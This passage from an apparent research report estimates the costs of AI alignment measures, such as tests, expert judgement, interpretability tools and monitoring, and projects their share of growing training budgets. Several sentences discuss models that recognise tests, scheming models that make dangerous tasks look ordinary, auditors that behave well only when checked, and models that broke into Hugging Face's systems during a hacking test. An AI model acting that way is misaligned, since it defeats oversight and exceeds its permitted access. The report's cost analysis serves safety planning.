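For example, 1,000 environments at $2,000 each cost $2 million. The table shows the total cost over five generations if prices stay constant and if they triple each generation.

| Share rebuilt per generation | Constant prices | Prices triple each generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2 million | $2 million |
| 10% | $2.8 million | $26 million |
| 50% | $6 million | $122 million |
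| 100% | $10 million | $242 million |

If prices stay constant, rebuilding everything each generation costs five times as much as buying it once. If prices triple each generation, rebuilding 10% each time costs more than twice as much as rebuilding everything at constant prices. If the training budget also triples, the replacements take up a constant share of it, as expected from Mechanize's argument. A developer should therefore record both the share it replaces and the price of comparable replacements.

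Automation could lower these costs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, automated researchers based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for fixes to ten kinds of misbehaviour. Each trial trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The best automated fixes also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they outperformed the fixes of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. If training text grows in proportion to parameter count, a model 4.7 times larger takes about 22 times as much compute to train, so some fixes may still work after a substantial increase in training compute.

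Automated researchers that repair misbehaviour need tests that measure it. For privacy violations, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three public benchmarks. If models learn to recognise the available tests, the automated researchers may produce fixes that improve scores but do little to reduce the misbehaviour. The developer would then have to pay for new tests, even if repairs had become cheaper.

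Fresh tests are also the most direct way to find out whether old alignment data still works. The developer writes these tests after finishing the training data and keeps them out of training. It then compares three versions of the new model: one trained without alignment data, one with the old data and one with rebuilt data. If the old data works as well as the rebuilt data on the fresh tests, it is still a durable asset. If it helps only on the old tests, the developer should count the data as a recurring cost.

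The number of tests needed depends on how rare the misbehaviour has to be. If a model passes all of n independent tests, the developer can be about 95% confident that its failure rate on tests of that kind is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests, and below 0.1% about 3,000. At $200 to $2,000 per test, 300 tests cost $60,000 to $600,000, and 3,000 cost $600,000 to $6 million. AI-written tests could be far cheaper, but the developer would have to check that they are realistic and differ enough from one another. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If the model recognises the tests, running more of them cannot establish this.

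## Estimating costs that rise with capability

Capability-driven costs can rise even when the training budget doesn't, because developers keep finding ways to train better models for the same money. It takes far longer to check the work of a model that carries out week-long software projects than that of a model that summarises emails, even if both cost $100 million to train.

To estimate costs that rise with capability, a developer needs a measure of capability. A common one is the time horizon, from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times human experts on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long the experts take on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's results, in which the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4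 in 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

### Safety tax functions

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes these costs with a curve. For each capability level C of a dangerous technology, the curve gives the safety level S that would avert the danger.

Some problems need to be solved only once. Builders who discover fire-resistant materials can use them in much larger buildings too, so S climbs until someone finds the solution and then stays flat. Other problems are ongoing. In computer security, every advance opens new ways to attack, so S keeps climbing. Many problems are a mixture of the two. For example, error-correcting codes solved the problem of garbled signals, but using them still makes every transmission slightly less efficient.

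Cotton-Barratt measures both C and S by the total investment needed to reach them, in dollars or months of research. The safety tax is then S divided by C. If the tax is a constant t, then S = tC, and taking logarithms gives

log S = log C + log t.

On log-log axes, where each step multiplies the amount by ten, a proportional cost is a line that rises one step for every step across. A 10% tax and a 0.1% tax are parallel diagonals two steps apart. On ordinary axes, the 0.1% line would be almost indistinguishable from the horizontal axis.

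The investment a technology needs can cross these diagonals. If that investment rises tenfold while capability investment rises a hundredfold, the curve goes up one step for every two steps across, and the tax falls to a tenth of its earlier level. An ongoing problem can therefore still meet Christiano's sublinear criterion. If the curve is steeper than the diagonals, the tax rises.

Four features of the curve affect how hard it is for competing developers to agree to pay the tax. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the height of its peak matters most. Developers could fairly easily keep paying a tax that never exceeded 0.1%, but would need very serious coordination if safety ever required 1,000 times as much investment as capabilities.

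The second feature is how suddenly the peak arrives. Suppose developers have invested $10 billion in capabilities and $100 million in safety, a tax of 1%. Another $10 billion of capability work brings them to a level that requires $1.1 billion of safety investment in total. The overall tax is only 5.5%, but during that period they have to spend $1 billion on safety, which is 10% of their capability spending and ten times the old rate.

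The length of the peak matters because people may accept a large expense more readily if it is a one-off. The last feature is the long-run level, which matters because competition has more time to weaken a permanent agreement.

Each curve also assumes a particular tolerance for risk, and a stricter standard gives a higher curve. For AI these curves may lie far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Cotton-Barratt points out other limits of the model. It treats capability and safety as single numbers, although investment in one kind of safety may be of little use for another kind of AI. It also combines the cost of research with the cost of applying the results, and leaves out work that can't start until a certain capability exists.

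### Where the peak might fall

Cotton-Barratt expects the cost of safety to peak at intermediate capability for most technologies. A weak technology needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only the safety measures themselves, because nothing important is left to discover. In between, developers must also fund the safety research. Costs could peak several times, or never rise above their long-run level if developers finish the safety research early.

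For AI, Cotton-Barratt places the peak at mild to moderate superintelligence, when systems are somewhat better than people at tasks such as research and strategic planning. Systems at about human level have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build up independent power, or to run a secret AI laboratory, which would need an enormous amount of compute. A system that tried to steer its developer from within would have to outwit people who were watching for such attempts.

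Strongly superintelligent systems could do much more damage than moderately superintelligent ones, but Cotton-Barratt argues that by the time they exist, the moderately superintelligent ones will probably have worked out much of the theory and practice of alignment, and some designs may need little oversight. In the middle period, when AI is moderately superintelligent, the danger is already serious and alignment research is unfinished. AI is also most likely to have automated capabilities research much better than safety research during this period, partly because progress on capabilities is easier to score.

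Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in this picture, which rests on judgement rather than data. The estimate of a low tax at human level covers only existential risks, while companies already pay to prevent blackmail and sabotage. It also depends on developers continuing to look for scheming, which costs money. He acknowledges that safety research could be the easier kind to automate, although the period would still be risky as long as nobody could count on that. A new way of building AI could also make old alignment methods obsolete, which might cause a second peak.

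The fall after the peak also depends on AI systems that reason well about questions nobody can test directly. Cotton-Barratt expects developers to produce them by training on similar questions whose answers they know. So far this ability lags behind others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes exponential progress on tasks that a program can check, but models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This supports the idea that safety research will be harder to automate, but also makes a fall in the tax soon after the peak less certain.

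### When the existing method stops working

A developer can measure how costs have changed so far, but can't read next year's costs from Cotton-Barratt's curve. Suppose that checking a model's work costs $100 for a task that takes a human one hour and $500 for a ten-hour task. If the cost keeps rising fivefold each time the task gets ten times longer, a 100-hour task will cost $2,500 to check.

Leike warns in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that existing techniques will eventually fail on more capable models, so the pattern may not hold. OpenAI saved time by reusing data and code in a process where people rate answers, but much of that saving may not carry over to one where AI assists the raters.

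A budget should therefore include a separate reserve for replacing the method. If a developer thinks there is a one in four chance that the next model will need a new method costing $40 million, the expected cost is $10 million. But the developer needs to be able to raise the full $40 million quickly, because the model's release may already be on hold.

### Human judgement

The cost of human judgement is the number of judgements multiplied by the hours each one takes, the hourly rate and the number of people who judge each item. More capable models can raise all four factors because they do more kinds of work, the work takes longer to check, fewer people are qualified to check it, and those people may disagree.

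Simple labels are very cheap. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), having a person label a TikTok comment as hate speech or not cost $0.083. *JudgmentBench* (2026) needed lawyers, and 51 of them made 3,069 judgements of answers to 30 tasks. Their time was worth about $48,500, or $15.80 per judgement. Medical work can cost far more. *Metric Match* (2026) gives a rate of up to $500 an hour for expert oncologists, and some labelling tasks take them several hours.

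The table applies these prices to 33,000 judgements, the number of prompts for which OpenAI's labellers ranked answers for InstructGPT. It assumes that an oncologist takes three hours.

| Work to judge | Cost per judgement | 33,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on social media | $0.083 | $2,700 |
| Answers to legal tasks | $15.80 | $520,000 |
| Difficult cancer cases | $1,500 | $50 million |

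The table shows how much more a developer may pay when a model moves into expert work, even if its training run is no larger. It doesn't show how fast the cost rises as one model improves, because it compares different kinds of work. The lawyers also worked quickly, averaging less than eight minutes per judgement. Once a model does better work than any available expert, a higher fee may not buy a reliable judgement.

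Part of the cost of human judgement is training the people who provide it. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a project in which people corrected AI-written descriptions of about 4,000 videos. The corrections took around 15 minutes per video, or 1,000 hours in total, but the largest single cost was training people to make them. Such training is a fixed cost as long as the work stays the same, but a developer may have to pay for it again when models take on new kinds of work.

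A developer can save money by reserving the most careful checks for the most dangerous work. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes using expensive, specialised agents for the less than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If the expensive agent costs ten times as much as the ordinary one and handles 1% of tasks, the overhead is 0.01 × 9 = 9%. If the share of dangerous tasks grows to 5% as models become more capable, the overhead rises to 45%. The developer also needs a reliable way to identify those tasks, and a scheming model would have a reason to make a dangerous task look ordinary.

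### Evaluations

Longer tasks cost more to add to a test because someone has to measure how long people take to complete them. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. He doubts that METR could easily find experienced programmers for work lasting several weeks, since many would have to leave their jobs.

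Estimates of the doubling time for models' time horizons range from about four to seven months. If test tasks have to lengthen at the same rate, the cost of timing one person on one task rises three- to eightfold each year.

METR's tests are already becoming too easy for the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an expanded set of tasks, announced only in late January, as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of them. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For Claude Opus 4.6, the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours.

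The model's attempts also get more expensive. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the time people need for 289 software and cybersecurity tasks with the fewest tokens any AI agent had used to solve each one. It finds that the tokens needed rise in proportion to human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes people ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task, which suggest an even steeper rise.

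A developer that doesn't pay for these tokens gets a misleading result. When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million per task, the estimated time horizon of the best models on cybersecurity tasks rose from about 2 hours to 14. A safety test with a low limit could miss a dangerous ability in the same way.

Suppose a developer builds a test with 100 tasks, pays one person $50 an hour to be timed on each task, and has the model attempt each task six times, as METR does. One of AISI's cybersecurity tests would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The table uses 30 million tokens for 20-hour tasks, AISI's power law for 160-hour tasks, and a price of $15 per million tokens.

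| Cost | 20-hour tasks | 160-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Timing people | $100,000 | $800,000 |
| Running the model | $270,000 | $1.2–2.2 million |
| Total | $370,000 | $2–3 million |

The estimate of running costs is probably too high, because agents spend many of their tokens rereading earlier text, which is cheaper. The total also leaves out the cost of designing the tasks. But it rises five- to eightfold even if the training budget stays at $100 million, which takes its share of that budget from about 0.4% to between 2% and 3%. If the budget grows tenfold over the same period, the share falls to between 0.2% and 0.3%.

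Developers have found it harder to reduce the compute needed for tests of agents than for older tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that researchers cut the compute for one large set of question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while ranking models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, the best comparable reduction was a factor of 2 to 3.5, because each attempt is long and its result varies.

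Reliable results also require repetition. One comparison of nine models on nine tests of agents cost about $40,000 with a single attempt at each task, and would cost about $320,000 with eight attempts. The larger figure is about $36,000 per model, or 0.04% of the cost of a $100 million training run. But a developer that tested 50 versions of a model during training would pay $1.8 million, or 1.8%.

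Testing also delays release. METR runs about 1,000 attempts for each model, which should take a day but usually takes at least one to two weeks because of equipment failures, faulty tasks and human checks for cheating.

### Interpretability tools

Developers must retrain many interpretability tools for each new model, and the cost grows with the model's size. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, converts a layer's activity into a long list of recognisable features and then reconstructs the activity from that list. A layer of width d usually has about 12d² parameters. An autoencoder with 16d features has 2 × 16d × d = 32d², or about 2.7 times as many.

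The compute for a full set, with one autoencoder per layer, follows from the same rules as for ordinary training. Training the set takes about 6 × 2.7 = 16 operations per model parameter and token, and running the model to produce the activity takes another 2. If the set trains on t tokens and the model trained on D, the cost relative to the model's training is

18Nt / 6ND = 3t/D.

With 5 billion tokens for the tools, the share is 2.7% for a model trained on 550 billion tokens and 0.15% for one trained on 10 trillion. The share doesn't depend on the model's size, which cancels out. But a more capable model may represent more concepts, and if it needs ten times as many features relative to its width, the share becomes 27t/D, nine times as high. Nobody has established how quickly the number of features has to grow, so a developer should test this part of the estimate first.

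A developer that needs to monitor only one behaviour can use much less compute. Peng and colleagues trained their tool for refusals in about 6.5 hours on one chip. That is roughly 0.03% of the 20,000 chip hours that Tice and colleagues needed to train a model of similar size, although the chips may have differed. Anthropic's tool for describing internal activity in ordinary language is at the other extreme, because it uses two models that are each as large as the one under study. If a developer trained the model under study with a hundred times the compute, split evenly between parameters and text, that model would be about ten times as large. The tool would then need about ten times the compute, assuming the same amount of training. Understanding a more capable model may also require training the tool for longer, and more time from the people who read the descriptions.

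### How much AI labour can save

AI can do some of this work. In the study of TikTok comments, labels from GPT-5.2 cost about $0.001 each, roughly 80 times less than human labels. For *EnactToM* (2026), an AI system wrote tasks that test whether AI agents can track what others know and believe. Each task cost $0.74 to write, but most failed the quality checks, so each usable task cost $9.70. At that price, 3,000 test scenarios would cost about $29,000, compared with at least $600,000 at the prices companies pay for RL tasks.

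The savings may be smaller for difficult tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) used a partly automated process to build tasks that take agents up to three hours. In these tasks, the agent sees examples of what a working scientific or engineering program does and has to reproduce the program. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 24 of the 30 tasks made this way, but only 13 of the other 47, nearly all of which people had designed individually. The automated tasks were cheaper to make but may need replacing sooner.

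AI also speeds up human researchers. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others did in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6. A similar gain would cut the staff time for technical safety work by about 45%. But the participants could measure their progress by timing the program, and people designing a realistic test for scheming can't measure theirs that way.

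AI has been less useful for that kind of work. When Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

AI labour can be worth using even when it is inefficient. Leike considers a case in which automated alignment research for a new model would take 1% of the model's development cost. If making the automated researchers safe requires 1,000% more compute, the research would still take only 11% of the development cost. He thinks developers could accept such a high alignment tax here because these systems don't compete for customers. But if the tax rises with each generation, the costs compound. At a tax of 10,000%, the same research would cost slightly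 more than developing the new model.

The developer also has to check whether the AI's judgements are right. One way is to plant known faults in a model's work and count how many an automated auditor finds, though this gives little evidence about faults nobody has thought of. Another is to have experts recheck a random sample. If the experts agreed with all of 3,000 judgements, that would suggest an error rate below 0.1% on similar work, by the same rule as for safety tests.

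That check costs about $47,000 at the lawyers' price and $4.5 million at the oncologists'. The cost is the same whether the auditor makes 100,000 judgements or 100 million, so AI labour can let the developer pay for checking once per auditor and kind of work, rather than for every judgement. But harder work still makes each check more expensive. If the auditor is capable of scheming, it may also behave well only when it expects someone to check, so the developer has to keep the sample secret until the auditor has finished.

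## Projecting the cost share as budgets grow

A developer with separate figures for a measure's fixed cost F and proportional rate p can use F/B + p to project the cost share at baseline budgets B it hasn't reached yet. For example, a measure might have a fixed cost of $20 million for data and staff time, plus a proportional cost of 3% more training compute.

| Baseline budget | Fixed part | Proportional part | Total cost | Cost share |
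|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $20 million | $3 million | $23 million | 23% |
| $1 billion | $20 million | $30 million | $50 million | 5% |
| $10 billion | $20 million | $300 million | $320 million | 3.2% |
| $100 billion | $20 million | $3 billion | $3.02 billion | 3.02% |

The fixed and proportional costs are equal at a budget of about $667 million ($20 million divided by 0.03). The first tenfold increase in the budget lowers the cost share by 18 percentage points, the next by 1.8 and the one after that by 0.18.

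Many developers are still near the top of the table or above it. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year. They attribute about 23% of that, or some $32 million, to final training runs for all the models it released. The measure would add about two thirds to the cost of those runs, even if MiniMax used one dataset for every model.

### Costs that grow at their own rate

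Some costs grow with the budget but not in step with it. A cost's elasticity, written e, is the percentage by which it rises when the baseline budget rises by 1%. A developer can write such a cost as kB^e, where k is a constant that makes the formula match a known cost. The cost share then has three terms:

F/B + p + kB^(e − 1).

With trials at two budgets, B₁ and B₂, that cost C₁ and C₂, the developer can estimate the elasticity as

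e = log(C₂/C₁) / log(B₂/B₁).

Suppose the measure also needs safety tests, which cost $2 million on a $100 million run, or 2% of the budget. The table shows what the tests alone would cost on larger runs.

| Elasticity | Cost at $1 billion | Cost at $10 billion | Share at $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $6.3 million | $20 million | 0.2% |
| 1 | $20 million | $200 million | 2% |
| 1.5 | $63 million | $2 billion | 20% |

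If the elasticity is below 1, the tests' cost share falls even though their total cost rises. At exactly 1, the tests are another proportional cost. Above 1, the share keeps growing, and with an elasticity of 1.5 the tests would cost as much as the baseline budget once that budget reached $250 billion.

A large fixed cost can hide a high elasticity at smaller budgets. With an elasticity of 1.5, the measure's total share, including the tests, is 25% at a budget of $100 million and 11.3% at $1 billion. A developer that stopped measuring at $1 billion would see that the share had more than halved, and might expect it to keep falling. But the share reaches its lowest point, about 11%, at a budget of roughly $740 million, and rises to 23% at $10 billion.

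Fitting a single elasticity to the total cost can cause the opposite mistake. Without the tests, the measure's cost rises from $23 million to $50 million as the budget grows from $100 million to $1 billion, which gives an elasticity of 0.34. If that elasticity held for the next tenfold increase, the measure would cost $109 million at a budget of $10 billion. It would instead cost $320 million, because the proportional part makes up a larger share of the cost as the budget grows.

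### Costs that come back with each generation

Projecting a recurring cost's share of the budget requires the growth rates of both. If the cost is multiplied by g from one model generation to the next, and the budget by h, the share is multiplied by g/h. For example, if the cost doubles and the budget quadruples each generation, the share halves each time. A $20 million cost on a $1 billion budget is a 2% share. Three generations later, the cost is $160 million on a $64 billion budget, or 0.25%.

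If a measure's cost doubles each generation while budgets quadruple, its elasticity is log 2 / log 4 = 0.5. A developer that measures 0.5 while budgets are growing quickly can't assume it will hold when growth slows, because if the cost is rising with model capability, it may keep doubling. In that case, if budgets only double, the elasticity is 1 and the cost share stays constant. If budgets grow by half, the elasticity is about 1.7 and the share rises by a third each generation.

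### How fast budgets are growing

Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget.

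These totals are a poor guide to the budget of a single training run, because they also include spending on experiments, on other models and on running models for customers. In 2024, final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on running its models at another $1.8 billion, and including that lowers the share to about 7%. Total spending can even rise while the compute used for a single run falls. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's spending on research computing would rise to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 that year, and its final run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

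The best figure for a single run is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million hours on H100 chips and cost $490 million. Epoch got the same cost from rental prices as from chip depreciation plus electricity. But both calculations use the same estimate of chip hours, which relies largely on xAI's often vague public statements.

A year later, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart of Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, shows the cost of the most expensive known run rising roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in March 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars, or doubling every year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the most expensive run would have cost about $1.7 billion by July 2026. Either growth has slowed, or companies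 have trained more expensive models without publishing enough to estimate the cost. An older Epoch AI study found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

The projected share of a recurring cost depends heavily on which of these rates is used. If a developer with a $500 million run has a recurring cost of $10 million, or 2% of the total, and that cost doubles every year, it reaches $80 million after three years.

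| What the growth rate describes | Growth per year | Budget after three years | Cost share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costliest known runs since GPT-4 | 2 times | $4 billion | 2% |
| Leading models' runs, older estimate | 2.4 times | $6.9 billion | 1.2% |
| Leading models' runs, 2026 estimate | 3.5 times | $21 billion | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's total compute spending | 4 times | $32 billion | 0.25% |

A developer that used Anthropic's total spending to project the cost of one run could expect the cost share to fall by seven eighths, even though it might not fall at all.

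As training budgets grow, a cost fixed in compute shrinks as a share of the budget faster than a cost fixed in dollars. *Trends in AI* reports that training compute grows fivefold a year, faster than training costs, largely because each dollar buys about 49% more chip performance every year. A test that always takes the same amount of compute therefore gets about a third cheaper each year, while an expert's fixed fee stays the same.

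### Which estimate matters most

A developer with limited time can change the figures one at a time to find out which ones to measure carefully. The next table uses the earlier measure with a $20 million fixed cost, a proportional rate of 3%, and tests that cost $2 million on a $100 million run. The elasticity of the test cost is set at 0.8.

| Change to the estimate | Share at $100 million | Share at $10 billion |
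|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 4.0% |
| Fixed cost is $40 million | 45% | 4.2% |
| Proportional rate is 6% | 28% | 7.0% |
| Tests cost $4 million on the small run | 27% | 4.8% |
| Tests have an elasticity of 1.2 | 25% | 8.2% |
| Tests have an elasticity of 1.5 | 25% | 23% |

On the small run, the fixed cost matters far more than anything else. On the large run, doubling the fixed cost adds only 0.2 percentage points to the cost share, while doubling the proportional rate adds 3. The elasticity can matter even more, but a trial at $100 million can't be used to estimate it, because the share at that budget is 25% whatever the elasticity is.

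An error in the future budget changes the projected share less in this example. If the large run costs $5 billion instead of $10 billion, the share is 4.3% instead of 4.0%. The budget forecast becomes important when most of the cost recurs and grows at a rate independent of the budget, as in the table of growth rates.

The effect of an error in the elasticity also grows with the distance of the projection. Suppose a developer runs trials at $10 million and $100 million, and overestimates the cost of the tests in the larger one by 50%. A projection to $10 billion starts 1.5 times too high and repeats the inflated growth over two more tenfold steps, so it ends up 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, times too high. If the smaller trial had been at $1 million instead, the same mistake would have made the projection 2.25 times too high, because the error would have been spread over two tenfold steps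 between the trials rather than one. By contrast, a 50% error in the proportional rate remains a 50% error at any budget.

A developer planning much larger runs should therefore mainly measure the proportional rate and any cost that might grow faster than the budget. At that scale, these figures are more useful than the price of the dataset, though the price is the easiest to look up.

### Two cases of automated alignment research

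In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike separates two cases, one of which is his example of automated alignment research. One case corresponds to a recurring cost and the other to a one-time cost.

In one case, every new generation of models needs a fixed amount of alignment work. If unaligned AI researchers could do the work for a fraction w of the new model's development cost, and aligned ones need T more compute, the cost share is

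w × (1 + T).

Leike's figures of 1% and 1,000% give 1% × 11 = 11%. The same tax would make a product eleven times as expensive to run, and Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive for a product with close competitors.

Growing budgets would make the tax easier to afford. If the untaxed work costs $10 million at either budget, it is 1% of a $1 billion budget but 0.25% of a $4 billion one. A tax of 1,000% would bring the total to 11% of the smaller budget, while the larger developer could pay a tax of 4,300% before reaching the same share.

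However, the taxes compound if they rise from one generation to the next. A reader asked Leike to explain this step, and one possible explanation uses the factor 1 + T. Each generation's aligned models do the research for the next, so if alignment makes them much less efficient, that research takes correspondingly more compute. Suppose the factor starts at 11 and doubles each generation, while the budget and the untaxed work stay the same. The cost share rises from 11% to 22%, 44% and 88%. If the factor still doubles but the budget quadruples each generation, the share falls from 11% to 5.5% and then 2.75%.

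The effect of compounding therefore depends on how fast the tax grows relative to the budget. If the untaxed work doubles each generation, as the tax does, the cost quadruples along with the budget and the share stays at 11%. If either grew faster, the share would rise.

In Leike's other case, a fixed amount of work leads to an indefinitely scalable solution, one that keeps working however capable models become. The cost share of any particular model then doesn't matter, only whether the total price X, including the tax, is less than Y, the amount humanity could raise before it is too late.

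If the research would cost $1 billion without the tax, a 1,000% tax raises the total cost to $11 billion. This prevents the discovery if only $5 billion is available, but if $100 billion is available, it just wastes $10 billion. Leike concludes that the tax matters little for the outcome unless the untaxed cost is very close to the budget. That holds for small taxes, but a 1,000% tax prevents the discovery whenever the budget is between 1 and 11 times the untaxed cost, which is a wide range. Nobody knows the total cost in advance, so a funder can't be sure whether the tax would prevent a project from succeeding.

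Nobody knows whether an indefinitely scalable solution exists, so a developer can't choose between the two cases, but it can work out what such a solution would be worth. Suppose the recurring research costs $110 million for the next model and doubles with each generation. The cumulative cost passes $11 billion at the seventh generation, so a permanent solution that cost $11 billion and was available from the start would pay for itself by then. Until someone finds one, developers have to pay the recurring cost on top of any spending on the search.

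In both cases, time may be a tighter limit than money. Leike warns that if alignment research can't keep up with capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause AI progress, which would be very difficult to coordinate. He therefore prioritizes reducing development costs and delays, and wants the work to start as early as possible.

### Where a falling share misleads

The cost share of the $20 million measure falls from 23% to 3.2% as the budget grows from $100 million to $10 billion, but its cost rises from $23 million to $320 million, about two thirds of what Grok 4 cost to train. A manager who approves spending has to find the $320 million and will compare it with other uses of the money. The share shows how large the cost is relative to the project's budget, and the developer should report the dollar amount next to it.

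The cost share can also fall because a developer does too little alignment work. If a company runs the same $2 million of tests on a $100 million model and on a $10 billion model, the share drops from 2% to 0.02%. The larger model may need many more tests, so the lower share doesn't necessarily mean that testing has become more efficient. Each cost projection should therefore state the safety target that the spending has to meet, such as a maximum rate of sabotage on fresh tests.

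Some inputs, such as specialist staff, can be too scarce for a larger budget to buy enough of them. Epoch AI estimated that research staff made up 29–49% of the development cost of important models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Suppose a measure needs 10 specialists who can judge whether a model is scheming, and the company has all 10. If the number needed doubles each generation while the number the company can find and train grows by half, then after three generations it will need 80 and have about 34. At $1 million each, 80 specialists would cost $80 million, or about 0.1% of a $64 billion budget, but the company can't carry out the measure without enough of them. If it tries to hire them from its competitors, their pay will rise, and the original cost estimate will be too low.

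A larger budget doesn't by itself reduce the share of development time spent on safety testing either. If testing takes three months and a company releases a new model every year, testing takes up a quarter of the cycle. If the company starts releasing every four months, the same testing takes up three quarters of it, even if its share of the budget has fallen to almost nothing. More chips can speed up the tests, but the developer still has to wait for people to read the results and for repairs that depend on them.

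The projection also fails if budgets stop growing, and they can't keep growing at recent rates for long. Anthropic's compute spending was running at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If it quadrupled every year, it would reach $640 billion in two years and about $2.6 trillion in three. Epoch AI puts the whole AI industry's capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year. Its *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but notes that keeping up the recent pace takes exponentially more capital.

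The supply of chips sets another limit. According to *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used to train leading models grows 5-fold. The largest runs therefore need about twice as large a share of the new computing power every year. At that rate, if the largest run needed 1% of it today, the largest run in less than seven years would need all of it.

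When budgets stop growing, a one-time cost that the developer has already paid adds no further expense, and a proportional cost keeps the same share. But a recurring cost that keeps rising takes a growing share. The $20 million cost that doubled each generation while budgets quadrupled fell from 2% to 0.25% of the budget over three generations. If the budget then stays at $64 billion and the cost keeps doubling, after three more generations it reaches $1.28 billion per generation, which is again 2% of the budget.

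## Judging whether developers will pay

A developer that can afford an alignment measure may still decide against it, because a competitor that skips the measure can charge less. How much this matters depends on whether the measure adds to the cost of every sale or has a fixed cost.

### How each kind of cost affects prices

Suppose two companies, A and B, sell similar AI subscriptions, and running the model costs each of them $50 per subscription per year. If A sells *a* million subscriptions and B sells *b* million, A can charge

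100 − 2a − b

dollars, and B's price follows the same rule with *a* and *b* swapped. Each company sells the number that earns it the most, given what the other sells, which economists call Cournot competition. With no safety measure, each sells 10 million subscriptions at $70 and makes $200 million a year.

Suppose a safety measure costs either $10 per subscription or a fixed $100 million a year. The two costs are equal at the original level of sales.

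| Who pays | A's price | A's subscriptions | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $70 | 10 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Only A, $10 per subscription | $74.67 | 7.3 million | $108 million | $228 million |
| Both, $10 per subscription | $76 | 8 million | $128 million | $128 million |
| Only A, $100 million | $70 | 10 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Both, $100 million | $70 | 10 million | $100 million | $100 million |

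When A pays alone, it loses about as much whether the cost is fixed or per subscription. But the cost per subscription also makes A raise its price, which loses it more than a quarter of its subscribers and gives B another $28 million. The fixed cost leaves A's price at $70, because that price already earned A the most it could and A owes the $100 million whatever it charges.

The total cost of a per-subscription charge grows with the market, while a fixed cost stays the same. In a market ten times as large, the per-subscription cost reduces A's profit by $924 million, and the fixed cost reduces it by $100 million, or 5%. In a market a tenth of the original size, each company would make $20 million without the measure. Paying $10 per subscription leaves A with about $11 million, but paying $100 million leaves it with a loss of $80 million. A fixed cost is therefore hardest on small developers,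 who have fewer sales to cover it.

A fixed cost can still raise prices if it drives a competitor out. If the law required a measure that cost each company $250 million a year, neither could cover it from its $200 million profit. Once one left the market, the other would sell 12.5 million subscriptions at $75 and keep $62.5 million after paying for the measure.

Companies don't always pass per-use costs on to customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the compute used to run models) that it covers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the extra compute. An accident can give a company its own reasons to pay for such measures. OpenAI expanded the monitoring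 after some of its models, during a test of their hacking skills, got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code.

### How much safety data companies buy

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much a company would spend for such reasons. In Tsoy's model, a provider sells access to an AI model, and several companies build competing products on it. The companies might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Accidents like this cost the agencies money through fines or lost reputation, and training on more safety data makes them rarer.

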